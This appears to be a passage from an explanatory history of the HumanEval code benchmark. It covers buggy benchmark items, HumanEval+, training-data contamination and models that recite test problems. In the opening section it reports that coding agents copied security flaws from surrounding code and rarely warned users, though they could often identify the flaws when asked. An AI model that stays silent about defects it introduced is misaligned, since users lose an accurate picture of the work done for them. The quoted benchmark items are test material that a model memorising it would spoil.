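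No one seems to have published a rerun of the 2021 prompts on current models. The closest test is in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). They tested agents that explore and edit a project's files on their own, using five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, they removed a piece of code where a known security flaw had once been and asked the agent to write it again. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They then tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the flaw.

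Every model did worse when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. Extra instructions changed the size of the gap but did not close it.

| Extra instruction | Gap between the two versions, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's existing style | 39 to 55 points |
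| Don't copy existing bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

This study also provides some of the evidence that the Codex paper lacked. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the flawed code they had written contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time on average. Without being asked, they rarely warned the user. Because the agents could often recognise the flaw and could usually write secure code when the surrounding code was secure, they come closer to meeting the 2021 definition than Codex did. However, the question came only after the agents had written the code, and asking directly about bugs invites an agent to look for them.

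Chen and colleagues predicted that the problem would probably persist as models grew, and might get worse. It has persisted in this form, but it is still unclear whether size makes it worse, because the five models differ in much more than size.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues is closer to the 2021 test in one way, because the flawed code was in separate programs that the agent did not need for its task. The agent had to write a new web application alongside finished ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was on average only 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no existing applications. When the existing flaws were of kinds that could not occur in the new application, the effect was small and inconsistent. Current agents therefore seem mainly to copy particular flaws that fit the task, whereas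 Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained bugs in unrelated functions.

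## Checking the benchmark after release

Public reaction in 2021 was mostly about Copilot, not HumanEval. In September, Cade Metz of *The New York Times* wrote that tools like Codex looked more likely to help professional programmers than to replace them. Many programmers were more concerned about the code used to train the model.

On 2 July the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of Copilot reproducing a famous routine from the 1999 game Quake III, including the original comments, and then adding the wrong licence. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, argued that training on public data is fair use under copyright law. GitHub also estimated that about 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions contained code copied word for word from the training data. On 28 July the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' right to study and change software, called Copilot "unacceptable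 and unjust" and offered to pay for papers on the legal questions. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the credit that open-source licences require.

A model that rarely copies code on average can still produce striking cases of copying, because it is most likely to memorise code that appears on GitHub many times. HumanEval would soon appear there many times.

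### MBPP and the spread of HumanEval

In August 2021, a month after the Codex paper, researchers at Google released MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). Crowd workers wrote its 974 short problems, each with three tests. Like OpenAI, Google measured functional correctness by running the programs that models wrote. The usual MBPP prompt includes the problem's tests, whereas HumanEval doesn't show the model its tests.

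HumanEval scores became standard in reports on new models. Google reported 26% for PaLM in April 2022, OpenAI reported 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic reported 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. According to Liu and colleagues, by April 2023 HumanEval was the most downloaded code-generation dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

Scores from different sources are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 21 points above OpenAI's own figure for a model of the same name. A newer version of the model or a different prompt could explain the gap.

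### Errors that users found

Users soon reported faults in individual problems. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/human-eval issues and pull requests*, an index of reports to the project as of about October 2024, lists complaints about the prompt of problem 47 (reported around late 2021), the reference solution of problem 95, and both the reference solution and tests of problem 163.

That one is easy to confirm. The docstring asks for the median of a list and gives this example:

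```
>>> median([-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20])
15.0
```

In order, the numbers are −10, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 1000. The middle two are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face shows that the test for this list requires 8.0 and that the reference solution returns it. A model will therefore fail if it adjusts its code to fit the example instead of applying the definition of a median.

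The same copy reveals a stranger fault in problem 33, `sort_third`. Its first three tests obtain the expected answer by calling `sort_third`, which is the name of the function under test. They compare the model's output with itself, so almost any function that returns a list passes them. (Later tests for this problem use fixed answers, so it can still reject a wrong program.)

One user wrongly claimed that the tests for problem 67 were impossible to satisfy; the reference solution passes them. Another user proposed a set of corrections to the dataset, and the proposal was still open more than a year later. Leaving the files unchanged preserves their errors but keeps old and new scores comparable.

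### HumanEval+

Liu and colleagues looked for weak tests systematically. Their program, EvalPlus, first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing inputs to generate new inputs likely to expose mistakes, about 30 per problem. It then makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to create about 1,000 more. For 83 of the problems, hand-written checks discard inputs that the function was never meant to handle. EvalPlus then runs the model's program and a reference solution on every input and marks the program wrong if any output differs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 for HumanEval by the same count.

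Problem 58 shows what the original tests missed. It asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer found the shared elements and sorted them correctly, but its last line, `return list(set(common_elems))`, turned the sorted list into a set and back, which can undo the sorting because Python sets have no guaranteed order.

HumanEval has four tests for this problem, with the correct answers `[1, 5, 653]`, `[2, 3]`, `[2, 3, 4]` and an empty list. ChatGPT's code passes all four by luck, because Python orders whole numbers in a set this small roughly by their remainder after division by 8, which keeps 2, 3 and 4 in order. But 8 has a remainder of 0, so it moves to the front. Liu and colleagues found that when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

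Almost every score fell across the 26 models tested. The largest falls were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. These are relative reductions, which can make small changes look large. With one answer per problem and no randomness, the largest fall was 23.1%, for InCoder-6.7B, which went from 26 solved problems to 20. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, a loss of 20 problems.

The evidence that better tests change the rankings is weaker. Without random sampling, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama both solved 73.2% of HumanEval, while Phind-CodeLlama, also open, solved 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind scored 67.1%, WizardCoder 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT was only two problems. With random sampling, ChatGPT outscored WizardCoder on HumanEval+ by 62.5% to 54.5%, and Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests.

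Liu and colleagues also found 18 faulty reference solutions, 11% of the set. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten is problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid and includes this line:

```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python groups the `and` part first, so the line rejects days above 30 in every month instead of only the four listed. The reference solution therefore treats 31 December 1999 as an invalid date, and none of the original tests reveals the error.

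Faults in HumanEval's reference solutions probably had little direct effect on scores, because most of the tests compare a program's output with a fixed answer, not with the reference solution's output. The faults matter more to anyone who trains a model on the solutions or uses them to produce new tests. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 solutions before building HumanEval+.

### The answers return to GitHub

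OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. But it then published HumanEval and its reference solutions on GitHub, so they could be in the training data of any later model.

In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's training data was contaminated with 25% of HumanEval. OpenAI had searched for shared runs of 50 characters, which can miss problems that have been reworded or code that has been translated into another programming language. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed that training on such versions still raises a model's score. When they trained CodeLlama 13B on reworded HumanEval problems, its score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for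 GPT-4. Training on solutions translated into C raised it to only 48.2%.

The same work produced the common estimate that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with open training sets. For each problem, Yang and colleagues collected the most similar items in a training set and asked GPT-4 whether any was a reworded version of it. They found matches for 8.5% of the problems in RedPajama, 15.9% in StarCoder-Data and 18.9% in The Stack. They searched only parts of these sets, between 2.4 and 16 GB, so the full sets may contain more matches.

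Later papers sometimes describe this estimate too strongly. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) calls it "direct overlap", but the method was designed to find reworded problems and relied on GPT-4 to determine what counted as one.

Some training data matches HumanEval's solutions by coincidence rather than through leakage. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched training data for code that matched HumanEval's reference solutions, either in text or in structure, ignoring names and spacing. They found perfect matches in The Stack for 18.9% of HumanEval's problems, and in the Pile, another open training set, for 12.2%. The Pile dates from 2020, before HumanEval existed, so its matches for 20 problems must come from programmers who had already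 written the same short functions.

Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, scored 9.8% on the full benchmark and 4.2% without those 20 problems. Memorised code may explain part of the drop, but problems with a common one-line solution are also among the easiest, so removing them would also lower the score of a model that had memorised nothing.

### Models that recite the test

In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues published more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained three solved HumanEval problems and a fourth to solve. They let each model continue past the end of the function, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens, four times per problem. They then searched the extra text for other HumanEval problems.

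A problem counted as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete signature and docstring, followed by the complete reference solution. The output could differ from the original in spacing and capital letters, but a correct solution with different code did not count as a leak.

After answering problem 66, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out problems 67 through 70 in order. It reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original docstring of problem 67.

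| Base model | Problem text reproduced | Text and reference solution reproduced | Usual score | Score with leaked problems marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 98.2% | 96.3% | 100% | 3.66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 78.0% | 73.8% | 98.78% | 25.76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0% | 9.1% | 76.37% | 67.84% |
| Hy3-preview | 18.9% | 6.7% | 88.72% | 82.62% |

These recitations are strong evidence that ERNIE and MiMo trained on HumanEval. A model might guess the solution to `strlen`, but not a long docstring with its spelling mistakes. The order of the recited problems also suggests that ERNIE learned from the dataset file or a complete copy of it. None of this shows whether Baidu included the file on purpose, since copies are easy to collect by accident.

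DeepSeek and Hy3 may also have trained on the problems, despite their lower rates. Each reproduced the text of about a fifth of them, and a model can learn from a problem without reciting it when prompted this way.

The adjusted scores in the last column of the table can understate how much of HumanEval a model could solve without help from memory, because they count every recited problem as wrong, including any that the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 problems and solved the other six. Its score of 3.66% (6/164) is therefore the highest it could have received.

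Among the other models, MiMo solved about 98% of the problems it had not recited, Hy3 about 89% and DeepSeek about 75%, all within two points of their usual scores. These results don't establish the models' ability either, because those problems may also have been in their training data, so a fair measurement would need new problems.

The adjusted score also depends heavily on the matching rule. On HumanEval+, ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the problems but met the full rule for only 6.1%, presumably because it had memorised OpenAI's reference solutions rather than the rewritten ones. Its adjusted score is 78.66% under the full rule and 1.22% if reproducing the problem text counts as a match.

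### Scores and uses in late 2026

The four base models score between 76% and 100% on HumanEval and between 71% and 85% on HumanEval+, which has harder tests. ERNIE drops from 100% to 84.76%, failing 25 problems. Up to 18 of those failures could come from memorizing OpenAI's faulty reference solutions.

HumanEval no longer separates strong models from one another. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, describes it as saturated and treats HumanEval+ as a "legacy" link to earlier work. At the leading model launches of 2026, laboratories reported Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE more than any other coding benchmarks. DeepSWE consists of 113 long tasks in 91 real software projects.

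Kadam also found that HumanEval+ can mislead about which methods work. On the two models that were best at writing correct code in one try, almost every technique for improving code quality lowered the HumanEval+ score, one by as much as 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. One possible reason is that revising a memorised correct answer can do little to improve it and can easily break it.

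Researchers still use HumanEval when they want short, familiar tasks. Akli and colleagues gave ten models altered versions of its prompts, with vaguer words, a missing requirement or typing errors. For every 100 problems that went from pass to fail, 40 went from fail to pass. On LiveCodeBench, which uses longer contest problems, the two counts were nearly equal. Akli and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompts, which repeat the same information in several places. But a model that already passes most of HumanEval has few failures that could become passes, so some imbalance would appear even if prompt length made no difference.

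The problems also serve as exercises in formal verification, or proving that a program is correct. Contributors to *Verified hand-written Lean solutions to HumanEval*, a project on the code-sharing site Reservoir, write solutions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check such proofs. A similar project uses Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Unlike a unit test, a proof covers every input the specification allows, so it would have caught the error in ChatGPT's answer to problem 58.
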